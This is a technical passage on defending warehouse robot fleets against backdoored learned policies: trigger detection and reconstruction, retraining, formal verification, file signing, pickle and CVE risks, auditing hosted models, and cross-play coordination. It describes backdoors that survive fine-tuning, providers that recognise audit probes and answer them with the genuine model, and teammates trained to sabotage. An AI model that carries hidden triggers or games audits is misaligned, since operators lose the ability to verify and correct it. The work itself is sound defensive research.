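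Newer detectors learn what a policy's activations look like in clean runs and raise an alarm when later activations differ. The detector in *TMT* (2026) checks whether the inputs to the main network resemble those from clean runs. It also predicts how a layer will change its inputs and measures the prediction error. Fitting the detector requires trusted clean runs, but not training data, a known trigger or a clean copy of the policy.

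*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches the camera image for a small region that, when masked, returns a measure of the model's internal uncertainty to normal. In the paper's own tests, which used visual triggers, the method made attacks succeed less often without harming ordinary performance.

The table compares these detectors with ReDiffuser, a more general method for spotting unfamiliar situations. *TMT* fitted each detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. The BadVLA backdoor disrupts the robot's task, GoBA makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

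| Detector | BadVLA: caught / false alarms | GoBA: caught / false alarms | DropVLA: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |

An integrator doesn't know which kind of backdoor a policy might have, so a detector's worst result matters more than its best. All three detectors would look excellent if they were tested only on BadVLA.

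TMT's figures probably overstate its performance as well. The detector chooses which layer to monitor after it has caught a triggered run on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, the part of the detector that doesn't depend on this choice caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs by itself. An operator whose robots have never set off the backdoor should perhaps expect a detection rate closer to that.

On a physical arm, the detector caught every triggered run on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms, though a simpler method did equally well. Each task had only 30 runs, and even 60 clean runs without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

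Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms in a busy warehouse. The eight robots make 96 deliveries an hour, so if each delivery counts as one run, a rate of 0.6% means a false alarm about every two hours. At 8.6%, there would be about eight an hour, and staff would soon start to ignore them.

### Reconstructing a likely trigger

A detector that waits for a trigger to appear may never encounter one. The integrator can instead search for triggers in a simulator, for example with the tree search described earlier. This search doesn't always require the weights, but the integrator needs them to repair the policy if the search finds a trigger.

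In *PolicyCleanse*, a learned adversary moves for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50 more while the program adds up the suspect policy's rewards. If the policy does unusually badly against this motionless opponent, the earlier moves were probably a trigger. The researchers tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, and identified all of them correctly. Searching from one random starting point caught only about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the four games, but searching from three caught them all.

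The search often found moves that differed from the planted trigger but had a similar effect. Training a policy to ignore those moves may therefore leave the real trigger working. The tests also covered only two-player contests. In a team, uncompromised members might compensate for the suspect policy and hide the fall in reward.

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the search for a trigger as an optimisation problem. The method looks for a likely trigger in a clean environment, without any knowledge of the attack, and then retrains the policy to remove the backdoor. Fang and colleagues ran it on nine backdoored StarCraft teams. It flagged two, one with three agents and one with five, and missed all three teams with eight agents.

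### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of bad policies but also flags 5% of good ones. Out of 100,000 policies, 100 are bad, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged policy is really bad is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The answer depends heavily on how common bad policies are.

| Share of policies that are bad | Chance that a flagged policy is bad | Chance that an unflagged policy is bad |
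|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | about 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 20 | 48.6% | about 1 in 180 |

Nobody knows the true share for robot policies, and it presumably differs between an established supplier and an anonymous upload. A second scanner of the same quality would raise the 1.8% to about 25% if the two scanners' errors were independent, but in practice the same harmless oddity in a policy might well trigger both.

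An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the next step is to search for a trigger. A sequence of moves that makes the robot fail every time in simulation is much stronger evidence than an alarm, because the integrator can repeat the test. It still doesn't prove malice, since Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own when they learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. A warehouse robot that fails whenever a neighbour reverses twice is a problem even if nobody planned the failure.

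### Restricting the policy to familiar observations

One repair leaves the weights alone and changes what reaches them. Bharti and colleagues proposed it in 2022, with a mathematical guarantee that depends on certain assumptions. The integrator collects observations from clean operation and works out the main directions in which they vary. It then removes everything else from each new observation s before the policy receives it:

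s′ = Ps

where P is the projection onto those directions. If the trigger lies outside them, the policy never receives it.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared this projection with its own method on three video games. In Breakout, the projection raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 221, but lowered the score without the trigger from 445 to 212. Across the three games, it lowered the policy's normal score by between 46% and 61%. It also made play take more than five times as long. The projection may have had too little data, since in the timing test it used only 10 games of clean play, while the other methods used at least 1,000.

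On a robot, the projection can also remove things that are unfamiliar but real. If no pallet fell over while the operator was collecting clean observations, the projection might partly erase a fallen pallet from the robot's view. Yu and colleagues also note that the method supports only single agents.

### Training the backdoor away

Most integrators will fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had learned its backdoor from a training partner. After 128,000 further steps against normal players, the share of triggers that worked had fallen only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and frequent triggers still cut the policy's score from 9.4 to 3.1.

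The results for vision-language-action models are worse. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors in base models, the general models that users then adapt. After the models were fine-tuned on clean data, the attacks still worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time on two simulated benchmarks, and 79.8% of the time on real robots. On ordinary tasks, the backdoored models succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% for standard models. BadVLA, which wasn't designed to survive fine-tuning, still worked 32% to 39% of the time after it. An integrator therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

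Retraining repairs a policy better when it includes a reconstructed trigger. Yu and colleagues compared repairs on cooperative teams, using a backdoor triggered by a visual texture. The table shows the percentage of games won. SHINE, a method from 2024, also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy.

| Repair | QMIX team, no trigger | QMIX team, trigger | COMA team, no trigger | COMA team, trigger |
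|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
| Further training only | 98.6% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 93.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% |

These encouraging results come from teams. In the same study, further training helped agents much less in two-player contests with triggers made of several moves. In one contest, it raised the win rate under attack only from 18.3% to 27.7%, compared with 48.7% when no trigger was present.

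BIRD was better at repairing backdoored policies than at detecting them. Against cooperative triggers modelled on those in *BLAST*, it recovered about 82% of the lost performance, even though it had flagged only two of the nine original teams. An integrator that repaired only flagged policies would have left the other seven unrepaired. Repairing every downloaded policy might be worthwhile, since BIRD's whole procedure took about an hour and twenty minutes on four single-agent games. However, as the table shows, repair can lower normal performance by a few points.

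An integrator that can reproduce the real trigger can repair the policy using the policy's own behavior in clean scenes. *TMT* describes a preliminary test in which researchers recorded the backdoored policy's actions in a clean scene, then trained a copy to take the same actions both in that scene and in one containing the trigger. With the trigger present, success rates for three backdoors rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and ordinary performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This method requires no separate clean policy, but integrators usually don't have the trigger.

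None of these methods can certify that a backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues, who have worked on the problem for several years, call complete removal unsolved because some of the weakness may remain even when a repair seems to have worked.

### Proving limits on a small network

In formal verification, the integrator states a limit on the policy's behaviour and tries to prove that no input within a given range can make the policy break it. A successful proof covers any trigger within that range, so the integrator does not need to find the trigger first.

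Take an invented network that sets a robot's speed u in metres per second from its distance d to the nearest obstacle and its current speed v:

h₁ = max(0, d − 0.1v)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5v − d)

u = 0.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

The integrator wants to prove that u never exceeds 0.35 when an obstacle is within half a metre, at any current speed from 0 to 2. Within those ranges, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so u is at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. This bound is above the limit, but it is an overestimate because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach these maximums at the same time.

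The integrator splits the range of distances in two to get a tighter bound. The same calculation then gives at most 0.3 for distances up to 0.25 metres and at most 0.35 for distances from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The limit therefore holds for every combination of distance and speed, including those that were never tested.

Verification is hard to scale because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and a robot model may have billions of weights. Camera images add another problem because nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels show a person in the aisle. If a policy has memory, the proof must also cover every state its memory might hold. Verification is therefore most practical for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as one that limits speed near obstacles.

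The proof also covers only the stated property. A policy proven to obey a speed limit could still park a robot at a junction and block the others. Proving that eight robots won't block one another is much harder, because the proof has to account for all their positions over many steps.

### When to reject, retrain or accept

The integrator should reject a policy if a trigger search finds moves that reliably make it dangerous and another policy can do the job. In the warehouse, the operator could replace B with A or C, so it has little reason to rely on an uncertain repair. The integrator should also reject a policy whose network contains a component that the supplier can't explain.

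Retraining makes sense when the policy is hard to replace. The safest way is to start again from weights that the integrator has better reason to trust. If the integrator has to keep the suspect weights, it should include the reconstructed trigger in the training, then search again for triggers from new starting points. The operator then has to retest the retrained policy like any other update.

Most policies will fall between these cases, with no alarm or with one that further searching didn't confirm. The integrator can accept such a policy under restrictions that reflect what the inspection couldn't rule out. It might run B on only one or two robots, keep them out of the loading bay, where an outsider's robot could perform a trigger, and add a separate guard that can override their actions. It should also save their observations and activations to examine if one of them misbehaves. How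 much further to investigate depends on the harm the policy could do. An unconfirmed alarm may not justify another week of searching if the policy will only ever run on one slow robot in a fenced-off aisle.

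## Checking that the policy running is the one accepted

Every test and inspection described so far concerns one exact version of a policy. If the robots later run a different version, the results may no longer apply. The warehouse operator can check the files of policies A, B and C directly, but for the hosted policy D it has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Fingerprints and signatures for files

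A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The operator can therefore give its robots a simple rule:

load the policy only if SHA-256(file) = the fingerprint recorded at acceptance

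The rule has to cover every file that affects behaviour. Suppose a settings file multiplies the policy's speed output by 1.0, and someone changes that to 1.5. The robot now drives 50% faster, although the policy's weights are the same ones that passed the tests.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it doesn't show who made them. For that, the supplier needs to sign the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for doing this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The supplier's software lists every file in the bundle with its hash, then signs the list with a private key. The integrator recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered a file or the list since signing, the check fails.

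NVIDIA now signs every model version in its catalogue this way. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), an interview with Maruseac, mentions two incidents that show what signing can and can't detect. In one, security researchers uploaded malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to Hugging Face to show that a familiar name doesn't prove a model is genuine. A signature check would expose these versions because the researchers don't have Meta's key. In the other, interns sabotaged their colleagues' training run by tampering with a saved checkpoint. If the team had signed only the finished model, the sabotaged model would have had a valid signature.

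A signature lets the user check where a policy came from and that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but not whether it behaves well. If policy B has a backdoor when its supplier signs it, the signed copy has the same backdoor.

The supplier's signature also doesn't show which version the integrator tested, since last year's B and next month's B can both carry valid signatures. After testing, the integrator should therefore sign its own list of accepted files and set the robots to load only those. The robots should check their files against the list at every start, because someone could replace a file after installation.

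### Records of how a policy was made

Build provenance records who made a file, from what inputs and by what process. SLSA's *Build*, part of an open standard for software supply chains, grades this evidence.

| Level | What the supplier provides | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Reveals tampering after the build |
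| 3 | The same from a hardened platform, which keeps jobs apart and keeps its signing keys away from them | Makes tampering during the build much harder, even for insiders |

The training run is the closest thing a learned policy has to a build. A level 3 record for policy B could give the integrator good evidence that B came from the stated code and data, and that nobody interfered with the run. It wouldn't show that the data was free of poisoned examples. A dishonest supplier could also put a backdoor in its official training code and still get an accurate record.

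A bill of materials lists what a system contains. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum information that one for an AI system should include. For each model, this includes the version, producer, hash and any earlier models it was derived from. An entry for the compressed version of π0.5 described earlier should therefore lead back to both Multiverse Computing and Physical Intelligence. The list also covers datasets, connections to outside services and how the system uses the data it receives.

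These records are most useful when something goes wrong. If a supplier discovers that a dataset was poisoned, an operator with good records can quickly find which of its policies depend on it. But the records may be wrong. Sharif writes in a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two common formats for these lists document a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it. A supplier's signature on a list doesn't show that the list is complete.

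### Deciding whose signatures count

A signature check is useful only if the operator has decided which signers to accept. Many software systems leave much of that decision to a central authority. Qin and colleagues argue that this arrangement works poorly for robot fleets, partly because some sites have no internet connection and partly because a hospital and a warehouse may need to trust different publishers.

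In one design for robot "app stores", each site keeps a folder of public keys. An engineer copies a publisher's key into the folder to trust that publisher and deletes it to stop. All sites can download packages from one shared registry. Each site's own software, not the registry, checks a package's signature when installing it, without contacting anyone.

Qin and colleagues tested this with five packages from three publishers, A, B and C (not the warehouse's policies). A site that trusted A and B accepted four of the packages. A site that trusted A and C also accepted four, but not the same four. A third site that trusted only C accepted one.

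They then simulated 5,000 attacks, 1,000 of each of five kinds. The software rejected every package that came from an unknown publisher, had a forged signature, had changed after signing or came from a publisher whose key the site had deleted. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly show that the software works as intended. The fifth attack offered an old, vulnerable version with its genuine signature. The software rejected none of these when the site hadn't set a minimum version. When the site had set one, the software rejected 96.6%, and the other 34 got through because of unusual spacing or suffixes in their version numbers.

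An operator has to turn on two of these protections, the minimum version and the strict mode that refuses unsigned packages. The default mode installs unsigned packages after giving a warning. All the attack results come from strict mode.

The design's stated trade-off is fewer ways to detect and contain a stolen key. It has no public log where a publisher might notice a signature it didn't make, no shared list of revoked keys and no tool for replacing keys. If a supplier's key is stolen, someone has to delete the matching public key at every site. Qin and colleagues consider that adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. Deleting keys this way is probably manageable for eight robots.

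The design can also require several signatures. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into software updates that the company then signed with its genuine certificate, and about 18,000 customers received them. Checking that one signature could not have revealed the malicious code. Our warehouse could require signatures from both B's supplier and its own test team, but the second signature helps only if the team tests each version before signing.

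### Files that run programs

Some model files can run malicious code when they are loaded, before the policy chooses its first action. *DITTO* (2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which hold content in a fixed layout, from code-based formats, which can contain instructions for rebuilding a model. Python's pickle is the best-known code-based format. Loading a pickle file normally runs its instructions, which in a malicious file can steal passwords or install other software. Even an integrator who only wants to inspect the weights is at risk, because most inspection starts by loading the file.

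Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this danger by storing only numbers and short descriptions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that only 6.6% of models used it. The study also cites earlier work that found 91 malicious models on a model-sharing site, and a report on ways to evade scanners, such as delaying the harmful code. According to *PickleBall* (2025), monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the integrator should make sure its software loads the Safetensors file.

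A file that holds only numbers still needs a program that defines the network's layers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the risk then shifts to this program, which can do the same harm as a pickle file if it comes from an unverified source. The integrator should get the program from a trusted release and add the program's hash to the list of accepted files. It should also open new files on an isolated computer first.

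LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics toolkit, had a serious flaw of this kind. It can run a policy on a separate server that exchanges messages with the robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions up to 0.5.1 used pickle to read these messages. The connection also had no login or encryption, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the server or the robot's computer. Storing the policy as Safetensors would not have helped, because the dangerous data arrived in the messages.

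The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher told the developers about the flaw in December 2025. The developers acknowledged it in January and said that the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Another researcher published the details in April, while the flaw was still unpatched, and the developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which suggests that 0.6.0 included the fix as planned. However, the release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw, so an operator should confirm the fix before relying on it.

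NVIDIA's robotics software has had similar problems. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in GR00T that let a remote attacker take full control of a computer without logging in. NVIDIA has since fixed it. *CVE-2025-33210* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a critical flaw in versions of NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Lab before 2.3.0. Even an operator that uses a simulator only for testing could lose its test results, or the policies on the same machine, to an attacker.

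### When the policy is a service

The operator can't use any of the file checks to determine which model produced an action from policy D. As Sharif notes, signing a model's files doesn't cover its outputs, and encrypting the connection protects data only until it reaches the server.

The most ordinary risk is a silent update, in which the supplier improves its model without changing its name. A supplier can also send some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines language-model services that covertly replace the advertised model, for example to save money. The replacement may be a smaller model, or the same one with its weights rounded to save memory. If D's supplier did this at busy times, D might pass every test at night and behave differently during the morning rush. Suppliers of robot policies have a clear incentive to do this, but it is unknown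 how often they do.

Someone may also tamper with the data that travels between the robot and the model. The LeRobot flaw made this possible for anyone on the right network. Encryption and a login at both ends would stop most outsiders, but not someone who has broken into the supplier's systems. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service can change a robot's actions by changing the data its model receives. For instance, an intruder could replace D's current camera image with one of an empty aisle, and D would drive forward, as it should when the aisle is empty.

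Delay is easier to measure. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a common way to hide it, in which the robot carries out queued actions while the server computes the next ones. In one example, the computation took about 100 milliseconds, during which a warehouse robot at top speed would travel 20 centimetres. A longer queue can cover longer interruptions, but the robot then acts on older information. With one second of actions in the queue, it could travel 2 metres before responding to a pallet that has just fallen. In an outage, the queue soon runs out and the robot needs an onboard fallback.

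Hosted policies also expose camera images and locations. On LeRobot's unencrypted connection, anyone who could intercept the traffic could have read the robot's observations. Encryption protects images from eavesdroppers, but not from the supplier's staff or anyone who breaks into its servers. The G7 list suggests recording whether a service logs its inputs and uses them to improve its models. The operator can also send less data, for example by blurring faces and removing exact positions. It should make these changes before the acceptance tests, because D may behave differently with blurred images.

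### Fixing the version of a hosted policy

The simplest protection against a silent update is version pinning, where the operator requests a specific version, such as "D, 3 November", instead of the latest one. An honest supplier then keeps serving that version until an agreed date, which gives the operator time to test the next one, including with its teammates.

Pinning a version fixes only what the supplier counts as part of that version. Besides the model's weights, a service has a system prompt, software that resizes images, and limits on the actions it may return. If the supplier can change any of these without changing the version name, the behaviour the operator tested may change too. The contract should require a new version name for every change that can affect an action, including a change to the precision of the stored weights.

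The operator still has to trust the supplier to run the pinned version. The operator can check this by sending D some questions whose answers the operator already knows.

### Asking the same questions again

During acceptance testing, the operator saves a set of observations, called the probe set, and the actions that D returned for them. It later sends the probe set again and compares the new actions with the saved ones.

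Suppose that D is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same action for the same history, and that a new version changes 1% of its answers. The formula for the acceptance tests applies, with a changed answer in place of a failed run. The chance that 299 independent probes include at least one changed answer is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95%.

| Share of answers that changed | Probes for a 95% chance of noticing | Time at ten probes a second |
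|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 30 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 minutes |

The operator could easily run 299 probes before every shift. To be independent, the probes should come from different days, robots and parts of the warehouse. If D uses memory, each probe has to be a whole history. It also makes sense to add probes of rare but dangerous situations, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf, because a change could affect every such situation while altering far fewer than 1% of answers overall.

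The same weights can give slightly different numbers on different processors, so a small difference doesn't always mean a new version. The operator should set a tolerance in advance, which can allow speeds to differ by a millimetre per second but must still treat "left" and "right" as different answers.

This check will miss a change that is active only under a trigger, unless a probe contains that trigger. Repeating the same 299 probes doesn't help. Even 299 random five-move sequences would have only about a 9% chance of including one particular trigger out of 3,125. The probe set can show that D's ordinary behaviour has probably stayed the same, but it can't rule out a new backdoor.

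A dishonest supplier could also recognise the probes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses providers that detect test questions and answer them with the genuine model. Mixing the probes with normal traffic makes them harder to detect, but D's supplier already received every probe during acceptance testing, so it could store the answers and return them again. The check is therefore better at catching careless suppliers than those determined to cheat.

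### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose actions at random according to probabilities, so a different action on the same input may not mean the policy has changed. The operator then has to compare how often each action occurs.

Suppose D passes on the left 50% of the time at a certain junction, and a new version does so 60% of the time. The operator needs about 390 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard test. If the new version passes on the left 51% of the time, the operator needs about 39,000 from each. Detecting a small change therefore takes many more answers when the policy is random than when it is deterministic.

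The operator has better options if it holds a trusted copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a hosted language model with a copy on the tester's own computer. To apply a rank test to a policy, the operator gets one action from the service and 99 from its own copy for each observation, then ranks the service's action among the 100, for example by speed. If the two models are the same, the service's action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If it is among the fastest ten far more than 10% of the time, something has changed. Because the operator can run its copy on new observations, it never has to repeat one, which makes tests harder for a dishonest provider to recognise.

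Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, present a test that allows for slight differences in how honest providers run the same model. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested. It could also detect a provider that replaced the model in 10% of cases. Detection took a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents in total, and a few minutes of computing on the tester's side.

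Both methods are for language models and would need some adapting for policies that output movements. They could suit an open model such as Praxis-1, which an operator can both download and use as a hosted service. They don't suit policy D, because its supplier keeps the weights, but the operator can instead save many answers to each probe during acceptance testing and compare later answers with those.

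A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will give about 18 false alarms a year even if D never changes. It would be better to use a stricter limit and to repeat any failed test with new samples before taking D out of service.

### Evidence from the hardware

Attested hardware gives more direct evidence of what a server is running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's owner can't normally read or change. The operator sends the processor a random number. The processor calculates a hash of what it has loaded, then signs a message containing the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. Including the number prevents anyone from reusing an old message. If the hash matches that of the accepted version, the robot opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

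The hash must cover D's weights, its system prompt and the program that runs it. Otherwise the supplier could add a hidden instruction, as in *Silent Sabotage*, without changing the hash. The operator also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this approach as a promising way to prove integrity, but it works only if providers adopt it.

The same technique can protect the robots. A hacked robot could report the right hash while running something else, but a separate security chip that records what the robot's computer loads at start-up makes this much harder. The chip could also reveal that someone has replaced a robot in the team with an imitation.

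Whether this is fast enough depends on the robot's deadline. Suppose a warehouse robot needs each new action within 150 milliseconds. If the model takes 100 milliseconds and the network adds 15, that leaves 35. If the protected area slows the model by 10%, it adds another 10 milliseconds, and the system still meets its deadline. The initial check doesn't count against the deadline because it happens before the robot starts moving. The slowdown depends on the model and the processor, so the operator should measure it.

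The server could also sign each action, together with the version, a hash of the observation and a counter that prevents reuse. Sharif says no production system yet does anything like this. It should be fast enough, since Qin and colleagues needed only about 80 microseconds to check a small signed package on a laptop, and a warehouse robot travels less than a fifth of a millimetre in that time.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

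A proof of inference does not require trusting special hardware. The supplier publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, known as a commitment. With each action, it can send a proof that those weights produced the action from the given observation. The operator can check the proof without seeing the weights, which would suit suppliers like D's.

Producing a proof usually takes many times longer than running the model, and this is the main obstacle for robots. In the example above, the proof would have to take no more than 35 milliseconds, about a third of the time the model needs. If it took ten times as long as the model, it would arrive after a second, when the robot had travelled 2 metres.

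Proofs are more practical for checking actions afterwards. The supplier would sign a record of every action as it happens, and the operator would later request proofs for a random sample. Suppose D returns 10,000 actions in a shift and 300 of them come from the wrong model. If the operator requests proofs for 100 actions, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 300. If only one action came from the wrong model, the chance would be 1%. After an accident, the operator could instead request proofs for the actions just before it.

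## Replacing one member's policy with another

Suppose two warehouse robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle. Robots running policy A pass on the left, and robots running policy C pass on the right. Two robots with the same policy get past each other, but if one runs A and the other runs C, both move towards the same shelf and end up face to face.

Suppose the operator stages 1,000 of these meetings for each pairing and records how often the robots get past each other.

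| | Other robot runs A | Other robot runs C |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runs A | 99% | 3% |
| Robot runs C | 3% | 99% |

The side a robot passes on is one of the arbitrary conventions described earlier. The 99% figures are self-play scores, which measure how a policy does with the partners it trained with or with copies of itself. The 3% figures are cross-play scores, which measure how it does with partners that trained separately. For any number of policies,

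self-play = the average of J(πᵢ, πᵢ)

cross-play = the average of J(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs in which i and j differ

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that a large gap between the two shows that the policies rely on arbitrary conventions. Here the gap is 96 percentage points.

C's supplier can truthfully advertise a 99% success rate, and nobody has tampered with anything, unlike in the earlier attack that swapped in a backdoored imitation. But replacing A with C on one robot affects 7 of the team's 28 pairs. If every pair meets equally often, the team's success rate falls from 99% to 75%. At 40 meetings an hour, the warehouse's failures rise from one every two and a half hours to ten an hour.

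### Good scores that predict nothing

The best-known measurements of this problem come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. A perfect game scores 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents trained by the same method in separate runs. The base method, SAD, was the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is safe to play or discard.

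| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. A buyer who saw only the self-play scores could not tell which agents can work with an unfamiliar partner.

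The agents had developed private codes. In one agent's code, a hint at a certain colour meant "discard your first card", but in its new partner's code the same hint meant "play your second card". No person had written these codes, so a developer could hardly have documented them.

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a method that discourages these codes. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. An agent paired with a stranger trained the same way has a 1 in 9 chance of matching, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both can single out.

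To teach agents this, Other-Play trains each one with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a code that depends on blue stops working. In the aisle, φ would swap left and right for one of the robots. Always passing on the left would then fail half the time, and training would favour a rule that works either way. For example, the robot heading for the packing stations might keep going while the other pulls into a gap between the shelves. This is slower than passing, much as the tenth lever gives a smaller reward, but separate developers could both arrive at it because delaying a loaded robot is worse.

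Some evidence suggests that Other-Play also helps with human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. But the method needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for coloured cards and much harder for camera images. It also worked best with the simplest networks, and larger ones still developed incompatible strategies.

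Developers also have to agree to use Other-Play, and the suppliers of B, C and D have not. Wolski and colleagues tested whether Other-Play agents still cooperate when their training code differs as it might between programmers. They trained 176 agents with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, and agents from the same version averaged 4.89, so the coding details made no measurable difference. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only one game, and every agent used Other-Play.

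### Training for unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can join competent teammates without knowing in advance how they behave. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this research, gives the example of robots from different manufacturers sharing a warehouse. Developers usually create a varied set of practice teammates, train the agent with them, and test it with teammates that were not used in training.

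The choice of practice teammates matters a great deal. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, choose them by cooperative regret:

regret = the teammate's score with its best possible partner − its score with the agent

High regret means that the teammate can do well with some partner but not yet with this agent. ROTATE repeatedly trains a new teammate to raise the regret, then trains the agent to lower it. The agent also keeps training with earlier teammates so that it doesn't lose the ability to work with them.

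Without a safeguard, this process produces saboteurs, because a teammate can raise the regret by cooperating with its ideal partner and ruining the task for everyone else. The paper's example is a robot chef that cooks well but stops for good if anyone comes too close. ROTATE therefore also rewards teammates for staying competent in every situation that arises with the agent, not only from the start of the game. In more than a third of situations in a small test game, teammates trained without this safeguard almost always chose sabotage, while ROTATE's almost never did.

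ROTATE was tested with unfamiliar teammates on six tasks, a food-gathering game and five simulated kitchens. It had the highest average score on all of them except a kitchen where each cook can work almost independently. Because ROTATE excludes sabotage, the agent practises only with teammates that act in good faith. Its results are therefore not evidence of how it would cope with a malicious teammate in a warehouse.

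A later comparison, *JaxAHT*, gave competing methods equal amounts of training and tuned the settings of each. No method performed best on every task. ROTATE was among the three strongest overall, but so was a much simpler method from 2021 that collects teammates from different training runs and stages of training. Agents with a component for modelling their teammates did better in kitchens that require different roles, but worse in a small version of Hanabi.

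An agent might instead infer its partner's habits while they work together. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested agents that receive a record of earlier play and are supposed to use it to adapt without further training. Such agents do well on many solo tasks, but with unfamiliar teammates in a simulated kitchen, they often scored below simple random baselines, and they didn't improve as the record grew longer.

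Robots have had more success with the narrower problem of inferring what a partner can physically do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a method that infers a partner's limits from watching it, then plans around them. On new tasks with obstacles, it succeeded 85.2% of the time with two arms on fixed bases and 63.0% with two mobile arms. A planner that knew the true limits succeeded 88.9% and 70.4% of the time. Although a robot's movements reveal physical limits such as its reach, they may not show which side it will pass on until it turns.

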